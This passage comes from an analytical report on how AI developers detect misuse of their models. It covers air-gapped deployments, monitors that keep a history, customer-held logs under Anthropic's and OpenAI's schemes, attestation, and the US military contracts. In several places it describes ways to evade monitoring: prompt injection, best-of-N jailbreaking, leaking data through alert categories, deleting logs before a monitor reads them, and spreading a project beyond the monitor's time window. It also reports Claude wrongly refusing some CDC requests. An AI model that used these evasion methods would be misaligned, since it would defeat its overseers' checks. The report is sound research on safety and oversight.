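How much these losses matter depends on who can send requests to the model. Outsiders cannot connect to an air-gapped model, so misuse there requires an insider, a complicit customer or a compromised system, for example through a software update that somebody tampered with before staff carried it into the site. A document from outside can also contain instructions that redirect an AI agent that reads it (prompt injection). The agent might then do damage inside the site, but the outsider would have no connection through which to collect stolen data.

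The campaign in the worked example would therefore make little sense against air-gapped sites. The attackers would need 25 insiders or 25 break-ins to get a small amount of work from each site, even though they could buy hosted accounts from a reseller at a large discount. Tampered software is the main exception, because one supplier's update can reach many air-gapped sites and the staff at each might dismiss the same odd behaviour as a local fault.

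A bank might run a model on a sealed network for its payments staff. An employee who uses the model to plan a fraud has a named account, and the bank's log can contain all of the misuse rather than only a small part of it. Comparing that log with a shipping firm's would add little, although the bank would benefit from hearing about similar frauds at other banks. A more serious problem is that employees who administer the monitoring may be able to alter the log.

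The employee might also avoid the sealed model. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security operations centre staff, one participant reported that employees forwarded data to private email accounts to use ChatGPT despite company rules. Other participants recommended on-premises hosting to prevent leaks but relied on commercial cloud models themselves.

A retailer could run the same model on its own machines and use it to power a public shopping assistant. The developer receives no more data than it does from the bank, but anyone with a browser can send requests. If 25 companies do this, one attacker can open an account with each, and the worked example applies almost unchanged. The companies hold email and network addresses that could link the accounts, but none of them can see the others' records, and a ban at one has no effect at the others. Few people would think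 of this kind of deployment as isolated, because its users are on the open internet, but it would benefit most from cross-customer detection.

A front company, as in the dating-app case, is both the customer and the attacker, so better analysis of local records does not help. If the developer hosted the model, it might recognise the misuse from that customer's requests alone. In a local deployment, the developer mainly loses its direct view of the customer and, secondarily, the ability to compare that customer with others.

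Suppliers of other products look for dishonest customers. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that combined several streams of usage data from a security product and found abuse ten times more effectively. Isolation cuts off most data of this kind, leaving the developer with what it learned before the sale, such as who owns the customer and why the customer said it wanted the model. The cost of on-premises hardware and the months of installation probably put off small criminal groups, but they would not stop a state agency.

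All of this is reasoning about incentives, with little data to test it. Sokhansanj notes that misuse of local AI is hard to trace and that most of the evidence is extrapolated from AI in general. A shortage of known cases at isolated sites could mean that misuse there is rare or that outsiders don't hear about it.

### Monitors that keep a history

A single site can still keep records of what its own users did, and developers value such records. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required prompts and outputs from the company's most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for most customers that otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic says some attacks, including espionage and data extortion campaigns, become visible only across many requests. Those requests could all come from one customer.

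Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much remembering a user's earlier sessions helps a monitor detect misuse. Their monitor uses an expert-written list of the components that particular harmful projects need. After each session it records which components the user has obtained, and it raises an alarm when the user has enough of them. In 336 test scenarios it caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. Both rarely raised false alarms. The attacks covered only phishing and incendiary devices, and the monitor cannot detect a project that is not on the list.

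The benefit of keeping a history also depends on the model that reads it. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) kept each user's most suspicious requests and had a classifier judge them together. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Adding this memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a much smaller one. A site with little computing power to spare for monitoring may therefore get less from its logs. Attackers who adapted to the defence could still increase false alarms considerably.

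Both studies assume that the monitor can link requests from the same user. That assumption is weak for a public service, where people can open several accounts, but much safer inside a bank or ministry that issues each employee's login.

Keeping more history does not necessarily improve detection. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared a monitor that read the complete log with one that kept only the 50 most relevant fragments. The full-log monitor caught about half as many attacks when the test moved to cases visible only across sessions, even though the log fitted easily into the model's working memory. The 50-fragment monitor did not show this drop. Azarafrooz works for a security company, and each of the two test sets had only 54 scenarios, so the result is preliminary. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also found that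 detection declined as the history grew longer, and that long sessions gave monitors more chances to raise false alerts.

Timing is a further weakness. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. The paper's preferred type of monitor reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks that users had split into innocent-looking steps. But all 17 configurations were poor at raising the first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. An alarm raised after the task is complete still helps an investigator who is reviewing a log, but it is too late to prevent data from being stolen.

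Other monitors remember requests from many accounts. One of them, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses no account information. It was trained to recognise when separate requests serve the same harmful goal. It detected more than 76% of harmful goals absent from its training data, while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. These results look much better than Khilar's, but the task was different. TwinGate learned from thousands of examples of harmful goals, whereas Khilar's monitor looked for any unusual group. About one in a hundred tasks in TwinGate's data was malicious, which is probably far more than on a real service.

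Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, come closest to measuring how much detection improves when a monitor can compare accounts. They simulated hacking campaigns spread over several accounts and hid them among 100 times as many harmless conversations. A monitor that grouped similar requests from different accounts caught 65.8% of the campaigns, while one that judged each conversation separately caught 55%. Both falsely flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. With only ten times as much harmless traffic, the shared monitor caught 81 to 87% and the separate one 75%. The shared monitor's advantage narrowed when the volume of harmless traffic became very large.

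A gain of 11 percentage points is far smaller than the jump from 2.3% to 97.7% in the worked example. One reason is that a campaign counts towards the 55% if the monitor stops even one harmful request from any of the campaign's accounts, so that figure should be compared with the example's 44% chance that at least one team gets an alarm. Another is that the shared monitor had to find the related requests itself, whereas the example supplied the links. If the accounts belonged to different isolated customers, an alarm at one would leave the others running. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did not test a monitor that remembers each user separately, so their results do not show how much of the gain a customer could get from its own logs.

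## Automated checks on logs the customer keeps

A monitor can compare requests over time only if somebody stores them. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers disagreed about who should do so. Both companies settled on a similar arrangement in which the customer keeps the records and software reads them. The model still runs on hosted machines, but this is the closest either company has come to detecting misuse without letting its own staff see the data.

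### From 30-day retention to customer-held logs

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule took effect on 9 June on every platform that sold its strongest models. One reason for the rule was that checks that handle each prompt separately cannot connect the prompts in a best-of-N jailbreaking attack, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping the model will answer one.

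By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access left an entry in a log that the reviewers could not change. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* linked to a technical white paper on these controls.

Many customers still found the rule hard to accept. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to inform its own customers, amend contracts and audit the new storage. Some regulations restrict who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its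 business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) with stronger models. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Early testers reportedly included Microsoft and the data company Databricks.

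On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

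Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on two of the affected models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. So for up to twelve weeks, some customers could use these models on terms the June rule had excluded, without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic considered necessary. Anthropic presumably judged that risk acceptable for established companies.

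### What happens to a request

Suppose the insurer with the claims assistant turns on EFS. Its server sends a request to Anthropic as before, Anthropic's machines run the model, and classifiers still check the request on its way through. The prompt and response then go to storage in the insurer's cloud account, encrypted with the insurer's keys if it chooses. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

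Monitoring software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that somebody is using stolen or leaked credentials. Anthropic did not give the length of the window in its announcement, which matters because an attacker could spread a project over a longer period than the window covers.

If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The insurer's security team collects the report from cloud storage or through an API, looks up the conversations in its own log, and decides what to do.

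Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests and collects the answers later, stops accepting new jobs under EFS. Some other Claude features keep working, but EFS does not cover them. For example, Anthropic keeps a file that an employee uploads through its file service until somebody deletes it or it expires.

OpenAI's system is similar until it raises an alert. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) keep the content on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI is developing a version that stores the content on its own servers under the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff cannot open the content even after an alert, but the customer can choose to share it, for example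 to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because US law requires it to report such material.

Software ordinarily has to decrypt text before searching it for misuse, whoever owns the key. The promise that no employee can read the text therefore depends on the controls around that software, which OpenAI did not describe in the preview. OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September, and The Next Web pointed out in August that outsiders could not check the company's central claim without it. The paper may have been published, but it is hard to find.

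| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anthropic, or the cloud company on its own platform | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's infrastructure; OpenAI's servers in a version under development |
| Encryption keys | The customer's own keys are an option for eligible organisations | The customer's own keys are an option | The customer's keys, where OpenAI stores the content |
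| Who or what can read the content | Automated systems; approved reviewers in certain cases | The customer; automated systems | The customer; automated systems |
| Who receives an alert | The company that operates the monitoring | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI its category and severity |
| Who acts on an alert | The company that operates the monitoring | The customer | The customer and OpenAI |

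### What the developer learns from an alert

OpenAI has said what it receives when its system raises an alert. Anthropic states that flags go directly to the customer and that EFS requires no human review by Anthropic employees, but it does not say whether it also receives any information about the flags, such as a category or a weekly count.

Anthropic doesn't make clear in its documentation whether its right to keep flagged content for up to two years covers EFS, which it also describes as a form of ZDR. An endorsement in the September announcement, apparently from a security body for large banks, mentions defining "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". This suggests that such conditions exist, but the announcement doesn't list them.

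Who should get the alert depends on who is responsible for the misuse. If a thief has stolen the insurer's key, the insurer is a victim with a strong reason to act and local knowledge that Anthropic lacks. The speed of the alert also matters a great deal, but neither company stated it in its announcement.

If the customer is a front company, EFS sends the alert to the offender, who could ignore it or learn from it which behaviour the monitor detects. OpenAI's system also sends the customer the full alert, but OpenAI learns that something is wrong too and can close the account. Anthropic restricts EFS to eligible organisations, and a newly registered shell company would probably struggle to qualify. The announcement does not explain what makes an organisation eligible.

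OpenAI must make decisions with very little information. It cannot read the conversations to find out whether a bank's fraud alerts came from the bank's own fraud team. If OpenAI threatens to cut off access, the bank may have to choose between losing the service and disclosing the material it wanted to protect.

Shortly after OpenAI's preview, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Anthropic seems to have gone further than OpenAI with EFS, because the customer holds the case and Anthropic might not even hold the alert.

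According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on the data that EFS monitors, so an attack that one bank finds in its log will improve detection elsewhere only if the bank chooses to tell someone.

### Whether anyone compares customers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether it compares one customer's stored records with another's. OpenAI refers to coordination across accounts, and Anthropic aims to correlate data "across time and accounts", but both could mean monitoring within a single customer.

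The design of EFS makes it unlikely that the software would compare the full text of customers' logs. Each customer can keep its log in its own storage under its own keys, and one customer says in Anthropic's announcement that the logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to". To compare two customers, the software would have to combine some data from both logs, though not necessarily the conversations themselves. A scrambled network address or the fingerprint of a distinctive instruction might be enough, but neither company has described collecting such data from stored logs.

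Anthropic's original 30-day rule would have made comparison easier, because Anthropic held the recent prompts of all customers who bought directly and could search them together. Under EFS, Anthropic probably gives up much of that ability in exchange for privacy, at least for customers who choose their own storage.

The attacker in the earlier example has keys stolen from an insurer, a university and a shipping firm. Under EFS, all three security teams might receive a Safety Case and cancel their stolen keys. That would improve on checking each request separately, but each team would think it had dealt with an isolated theft, and nobody would have reason to look for other victims.

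Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would receive three signals, perhaps with the same category and severity. Without a link between them, the signals would be weak evidence of misuse, because false alarms could far outnumber them, as in the earlier worked example.

OpenAI may already receive the information it needs to connect the three thefts. A thief with a stolen key can contact OpenAI's servers directly, without going through the insurer's, so the requests would come from the thief's network address or that of a proxy. If the same address appeared with all three keys, and OpenAI kept it and matched it to the alerts, it could connect the thefts without reading any prompts, though the match would still need investigation. OpenAI's preview does not mention this step, but it would require no more content than the company already receives.

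Selling Claude through cloud companies divides the monitoring further. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. If the university bought Claude through Bedrock, the shipping firm through Google and the insurer directly from Anthropic, a different company would monitor each of them. Even if each company compared all of its own customers, none would see more than one of the thefts.

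Who handles the data depends on the product in Google's cloud, as it does in AWS's. Anthropic handles the data itself on a separate Google Cloud product and in Microsoft Foundry. A bank that uses both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service could have two monitors, each covering part of its traffic. The bank could combine the alerts in its own security system, because it receives both sets.

Software companies that build products on Claude could have a wider view of misuse than other customers. For example, if one of them sells a coding assistant to 200 firms and keeps all their conversations in one log, the monitor could notice the same attacker at several of those firms, provided it reads the whole log. This comparison would cover only organisations that share a software supplier.

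### Standing access to the log

Some critics question whether EFS should be called zero data retention. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, says it is closer to "zero data custody" because Anthropic has standing permission to read the stored data. The Stack likewise notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

Anthropic says that it doesn't store the data and that only automated systems read it. Customers can also monitor access when Anthropic encrypts data with a key they control, because their cloud provider records every operation Anthropic performs with that key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*. OpenAI says its staff have no access to the content and no copy of the customer's keys.

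The critics are right about the name. Under the older form of ZDR, no copy of an unflagged conversation remained unless the customer made one, but EFS requires the customer to keep a copy for at least as long as the monitoring window. A thief could steal that copy, or a court could order the customer to produce it. This might matter a great deal to a law firm but very little to a bank that already records what its staff do.

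Removing the standing permission would also end the monitoring. Gogia made the general point in CBINEWS that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Gogia thinks such systems are feasible but difficult to verify. A bank can see from an audit log that the monitor used its key at 2.14 a.m., but not what the monitor did with the text afterwards.

### Proving what the checking software does

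Special hardware can resolve part of that question. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read, a technique called confidential computing. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. If they match, the server sends the key that decrypts the log. This exchange is called remote attestation.

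A log therefore opens only for one particular program. If that program can send out only an alert's category and severity, the customer has a technical as well as a contractual reason to believe that its prompts stay private. Companies already sell the main parts of such a system. Frontier Research's *Fortanix Makes Kubernetes AI Earn Its Keys. The Trust Perimeter Just Moved* (2026) describes a product from the security company Fortanix that requires attestation before decrypting sensitive AI workloads, although Cisco had validated it only on a single machine in a public preview.

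OpenAI is clearly interested in the approach. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a team there that builds privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and calls this an open area of exploration. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement mentions trusted hardware, so customers can't assume that either system uses it.

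Attestation uses a fingerprint to identify a program, but the fingerprint does not show that the program is harmless. Somebody has to read the code and confirm that it does only what the developer promised. Publishing the developer's detection rules for this purpose would let attackers study them too, so an independent auditor would probably have to inspect them in private.

Tetali lists software updates among the open problems. Each change to the program changes its fingerprint, and developers write new detection rules whenever they find a new method of misuse. A bank that inspects every version will get those rules late, while one that approves every version automatically loses most of the protection. The developer could deliver the rules separately as data, without changing the program. But then the attestation wouldn't cover the rules, and somebody could write one that searches for merger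 plans instead of malware.

The alerts themselves can leak information. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, for example, there are 64 possible alerts, so each can carry six bits, or about one letter of text. A malicious program could spell out a document over thousands of alerts, so the customer would also need to limit how many alerts it can send.

Tetali also lists appeals and incidents, which are difficult to handle because the developer cannot see the customer's logs. If a classifier wrongly flags a hospital for misuse, the engineers who could fix the classifier may not have access to the conversation that caused the error. The hospital may have to reproduce the problem with made-up patient data.

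Customers and developers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical control of the machine. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected memory by tampering with the hardware. The provider or cloud company has that physical access in a hosted deployment, but the customer has it in a local one, and the customer may be the party the developer is trying to check.

Finally, attestation cannot show that the log is complete. On a hosted service, the provider handles every request and can make sure each one is logged, but the customer controls the storage and might be able to delete records or withdraw the key before the monitor reads them. A developer could then refuse further requests until the monitor regains access. In a local deployment, the customer's own machines also produce the log, so a dishonest administrator could leave out requests from the start.

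### Bait in two million prompts

A customer without such hardware has to rely largely on promises about what happens to its prompts. A recent experiment shows that some companies break these promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos placed bait in two million prompts and watched for anyone who used it. Moore's team found breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and companies that ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

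Between July and November 2026, a team sent bait to widely used AI services in the form of secrets that looked valid, such as AWS keys, passwords and web links, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. Each secret appeared in only one request, so if somebody later tried the password or opened the link, the team knew which request had leaked it and which route that request had taken.

McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, adds that the team traced about 2,000 routes between customer and model. Many passed through routers, which forward a request to one of several providers, and marketplaces, which give the job to the cheapest seller. One router sent traffic to a marketplace that it had not disclosed. Attackers had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The attackers tried some of the stolen AWS keys within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian,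 which sells tools to keep secrets out of prompts.

One AI laboratory opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts that carried a zero data retention (ZDR) setting. Automated visitors returned to links two or three days after a request, so somebody must have kept at least the links for that long. The laboratory may never have agreed to ZDR. McDaniel argues that the setting binds only the first company to receive the prompt, and that company may pass the text to others.

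OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and revoking ZDR eligibility for 125 endpoints (the individual model services it sends requests to). It said it had notified every customer who might be affected. Cornelißen reports that it also said nobody had compromised OpenRouter itself.

The experiment is good evidence about chains of intermediaries but weaker evidence about a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. It can also miss violations, since a company that stored every prompt but never used the bait would appear honest. Violations may therefore be more common than the results show.

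When customers keep the logs, the provider doesn't need a long-term copy. But prompts still have to pass through the provider's machines in readable form, where an intruder could copy them, so some customers still have a reason to run the model themselves. Those who stay on a hosted service could plant decoy information in their prompts and check whether anyone uses it.

### Why these checks need a connection

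Private Safety Processing and EFS both depend on a network. A hosted service answers the request and sends the record to the customer's storage. Monitoring software, run by the provider or a cloud company, then has to reach that storage, and OpenAI's signal has to reach OpenAI. At an air-gapped site, the insurer could log every prompt, but a monitor outside the building could not read the log.

Some on-premises systems stay connected to the vendor. Amazon's AI Factories, for example, keep a management link to AWS, so a monitor could perhaps run inside the building and send out only an alert's category and severity. Pogorelec's list of platforms for EFS does not include AI Factories, which Amazon announced a week later. Whether a customer would accept such a monitor depends on why it wanted isolation.

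For an air-gapped site, the developer would have to deliver the monitoring software with the model, and the site's own staff would have to run it and handle its alerts.

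## Safeguards inside a site with no outside connection

Google's Gemini is probably the best-documented commercial model that can run with no outside connection. Google sells it through Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software that reproduces part of its cloud inside a customer's building. The package comes in connected and air-gapped versions, and Google keeps far more control over the connected one.

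### Gemini on customers' hardware

For the connected version, the customer buys a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA processors, and a Google technician installs the software on site. According to Google Cloud, the model runs in the kind of protected memory described in the previous section, and the machine must keep proving to Google over the internet that nobody has altered its software. If these checks stop for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until they resume. The checks cover the software and not what people ask the model, but Google can tell from them that the machine is running. Google could presumably also stop the model by refusing to carry out the checks.

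The air-gapped version needs no such exchange. Google surveys the site, and a hardware company ships the equipment already built into racks. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, someone downloads the software where there is internet access, carries it in on a portable drive and checks the files' fingerprints. Google says it cannot shut this version down remotely, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*, and this is likely to appeal to buyers who worry about depending on foreign suppliers.

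Google also cannot monitor how much an air-gapped customer uses the model. The system calculates the bill on site, and Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* notes that consumption does not appear in Google's online console. Since the price depends on consumption, Google presumably receives a total when the customer pays, which may be the only usage figure that regularly leaves the site.

*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) states that Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version, while the connected version runs on the customer's own hardware. Google also has a portable air-gapped machine for use outside data centres. It weighs about 45 kilograms, and Google Cloud expects customers to move it on and off vehicles, so a developer might have to locate the machine before inspecting it.

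Cirrascale, an AI computing provider, sells Gemini on Dell hardware in both connected and air-gapped forms. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If somebody tampers with the machine, it shuts down and the customer has to send it back. Installing a new version of the model requires a private connection, which briefly opens the air gap.

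These safeguards protect the model from theft. Dell describes encryption that covers the model and the customer's data from main memory to GPU memory. They also help a little against misuse, because a customer who cannot copy the weights cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals. But they don't record what people do with the model. On Cirrascale's machine, users' inputs disappear at the end of each session unless the customer chooses to save them. That default suits a law firm, but an investigator would have no inputs from past sessions to review.

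### What each local safeguard can catch

A developer can deliver some safeguards with the model and require others by contract. The table lists the main ones.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Why it does not link events at different sites |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Openly harmful requests | Each copy of the model answers without any information about the others |
| A classifier shipped with the model | Misuse that resembles its training examples, including requests the model would answer | Its scores stay on site |
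| A tamper-evident log | Altered records, and past misuse if somebody searches for it | It covers one site |
| Review by the customer's staff | Employees whose requests don't fit their jobs | Reviewers see only their own organisation |
| Cleared developer staff on site | Misuse that the customer's staff miss or tolerate | Secrecy rules may forbid them to take details elsewhere |
| Inspections | Missing logs and disabled safeguards | Visits may be months apart, and inspectors may not be allowed to copy records |
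| Contract terms | Nothing directly, but they give the developer grounds to inspect or end the contract | They produce no data unless they require reports |
| Checks on the buyer | Front companies and buyers with a bad record | They happen before there is any use to compare |

Refusals work without staff or a connection, but mistaken refusals are hard to correct at a sealed site. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit covered below, reports that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An air-gapped laboratory might wait much longer for a fix, because nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software, and Anthropic has to train a new model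 to replace it. A developer may therefore prefer to loosen refusals before delivery. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the company trained Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, to work with classified material that the standard models may refuse to handle.

A classifier is easier to replace. Google's on-premises package launched with tools to detect harmful content and enforce policies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Claude Gov's monitor is more limited. It records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the monitor is useful only if someone at the customer reads them. At a sealed site, only the site's own staff can notice an employee who tries hundreds of wordings until one gets past a classifier.

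For AI agents, Microsoft recommends a control that doesn't depend on detecting bad intentions. A simple program outside the model holds a list of permitted actions and releases passwords or keys only for those. If an agent in a bank's payments department proposes a transfer, the program checks the amount and recipient against fixed limits. This works equally well without a connection, but it cannot stop a harmful action that falls within the limits or a user who only wants information.

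Most of the other safeguards depend on a trustworthy log. In a common design, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If an administrator changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and hiding the change requires recomputing every later entry. An administrator with full control could do that, so someone else, such as the bank's audit department or even the developer, has to hold a recent fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals practically nothing about the prompts, so a site that would never release its log might give the developer the fingerprint on paper. An inspector who arrived a year later could then use it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the earlier entries.

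Google's system can trace and log every call to a model, according to Sambi. The customer decides whether anyone reviews the logs. A front company has no reason to review them, and a small organisation may not have the staff.

Of the people listed in the table, only cleared developer staff and inspectors might connect events at two sites, because someone who works at both could recognise the same trick. That would take luck, and if the work is classified, the person might not be allowed to mention it. Clearances are also slow to get; Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting.

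Checks on the buyer matter most when the customer itself is dishonest, since nearly every later safeguard relies on the customer's cooperation. Before installing Gemini, Google already surveys air-gapped sites, and for the connected version it collects the hardware's identification numbers and sends a technician. These steps are meant to ensure that the system will run, but a shell company would find it hard to complete them without leaving a trail. Checks at the time of sale cannot rule out a rogue employee or a later change of ownership.

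### Updates that travel one way

A sealed site can still benefit from what the developer learns about misuse elsewhere, if new detection rules can be brought in. The strictest sites carry them in on a drive. Others use a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. OPSWAT (2024), which makes such devices, describes a sending unit that transmits light to a receiving unit over an optical link with no return path. With the sending unit outside the site and the receiving unit inside, rules can enter but prompts cannot leave by that route.

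Security companies have sold safeguards for isolated sites for years. The ordinary products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, send information about suspicious files and websites to a central network, which by 2015 protected more than 80 million users. For businesses and government bodies that could not allow this, Kaspersky built Private Security Network, which keeps a copy of the central database on servers inside the customer's building (The Hans India, 2015). Kaspersky's *Private cloud for isolated infrastructures* compares it to a data diode, because the local server receives updates from the central network but sends nothing back.

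Kaspersky advertises that information about new threats reaches these customers in under 60 seconds, compared with up to four hours for standard security products. These are the vendor's own figures, and they assume an inward link that is always open. Hand-carried updates are far slower. If a drive arrives every 30 days and the customer tests each update for a week before installing it, a new rule takes an average of 22 days to come into use, with 15 spent waiting for the next delivery and 7 in testing. The worst case is 37 days. That is too slow to stop a fraud that takes two weeks, but if the site has kept its log, it can detect the fraud afterward by running the new rule over the old entries.

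The precedent is encouraging, but AI misuse is harder to list than malware. A known malicious file has the same fingerprint at every site. Some signs of AI misuse are nearly as exact, such as the identical operating instructions that Anthropic found in the workspaces of one propaganda network. Many others are patterns of behaviour, and a rule for detecting those needs an alert threshold that fits the site's own traffic. The developer has never seen that traffic, so the customer would have to adjust the threshold itself. Kaspersky lets customers add their own entries to the local database, and a bank could similarly write rules for its own AI system.

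Private Security Network also works only because other customers stay connected. Its users receive information the central network gathers from them but contribute none themselves, which isn't a problem while those users are a small minority. Organisations with sealed AI systems could at least report incidents by hand, through the formal exchange a later section covers.

An inward channel also requires trust in the sender. The US Congress banned federal agencies from using Kaspersky's products because the Russian government might use the products' access to compromise sensitive systems. Anthropic cited the case in its brief as an example of what the law on supply-chain risk was meant to prevent. A diode would stop such a supplier from receiving secrets through the update channel, but not from sending in something harmful. In 2026, the US Department of War raised a similar concern about Anthropic.

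### The US military agreements

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions, and at the end of February Hegseth announced that the department would exclude the company as a supply-chain risk. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply the department with models for classified work.

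OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argued that these limits were "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements because its models would run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (machines in the field). OpenAI would run and update its own classifiers in the cloud, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be involved. OpenAI could also end the contract if the government broke it.

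OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is plausible for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone that is still connected. Surveillance is harder to police with a classifier, because a request to match phone records with addresses looks much the same whether the people are foreign suspects or American citizens, and the text may not show what legal authority the analyst has. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to ask the analyst. OpenAI did not say whether its alerts could leave the classified network, so there is no reason to think it can compare them with activity on its commercial service.

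As with Bedrock, a developer may be unable to monitor its model even when the model runs in a cloud. Claude Gov reached the department through partner companies' platforms, and Anthropic saw none of its use. In April 2026, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no continuing access to the models after deployment, could neither operate nor read any monitoring system, and could influence how the models worked only beforehand. Anthropic had an obvious interest in stressing this, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage military operations. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see prompts or change or shut down a deployed model, and the government had backed away from its claim of a back door. OpenAI's agreement therefore differs mainly in who runs the safeguards.

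Anthropic had two firm prohibitions but no technical means of detecting violations. The court called the limits purely contractual. The company could only ask customers how they used Claude, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's case against it included one such inquiry, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

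The government holds that a supplier should have no say in how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also said Anthropic had proposed that the department call for permission, in real time, whenever it needed an exception to the limits. Anthropic denied wanting any role in approving operations. Michael also objected to trained refusals. In The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he complained that policy preferences built into the model could leave soldiers with ineffective equipment.

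Part of this argument is hard to dispute. A commander cannot wait for a company's permission during an attack, and elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters for military decisions. Amodei himself wrote that such decisions belong to the department. The evidence that Anthropic would or could interfere was much weaker. In August the California court struck down one of the two orders against the company, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

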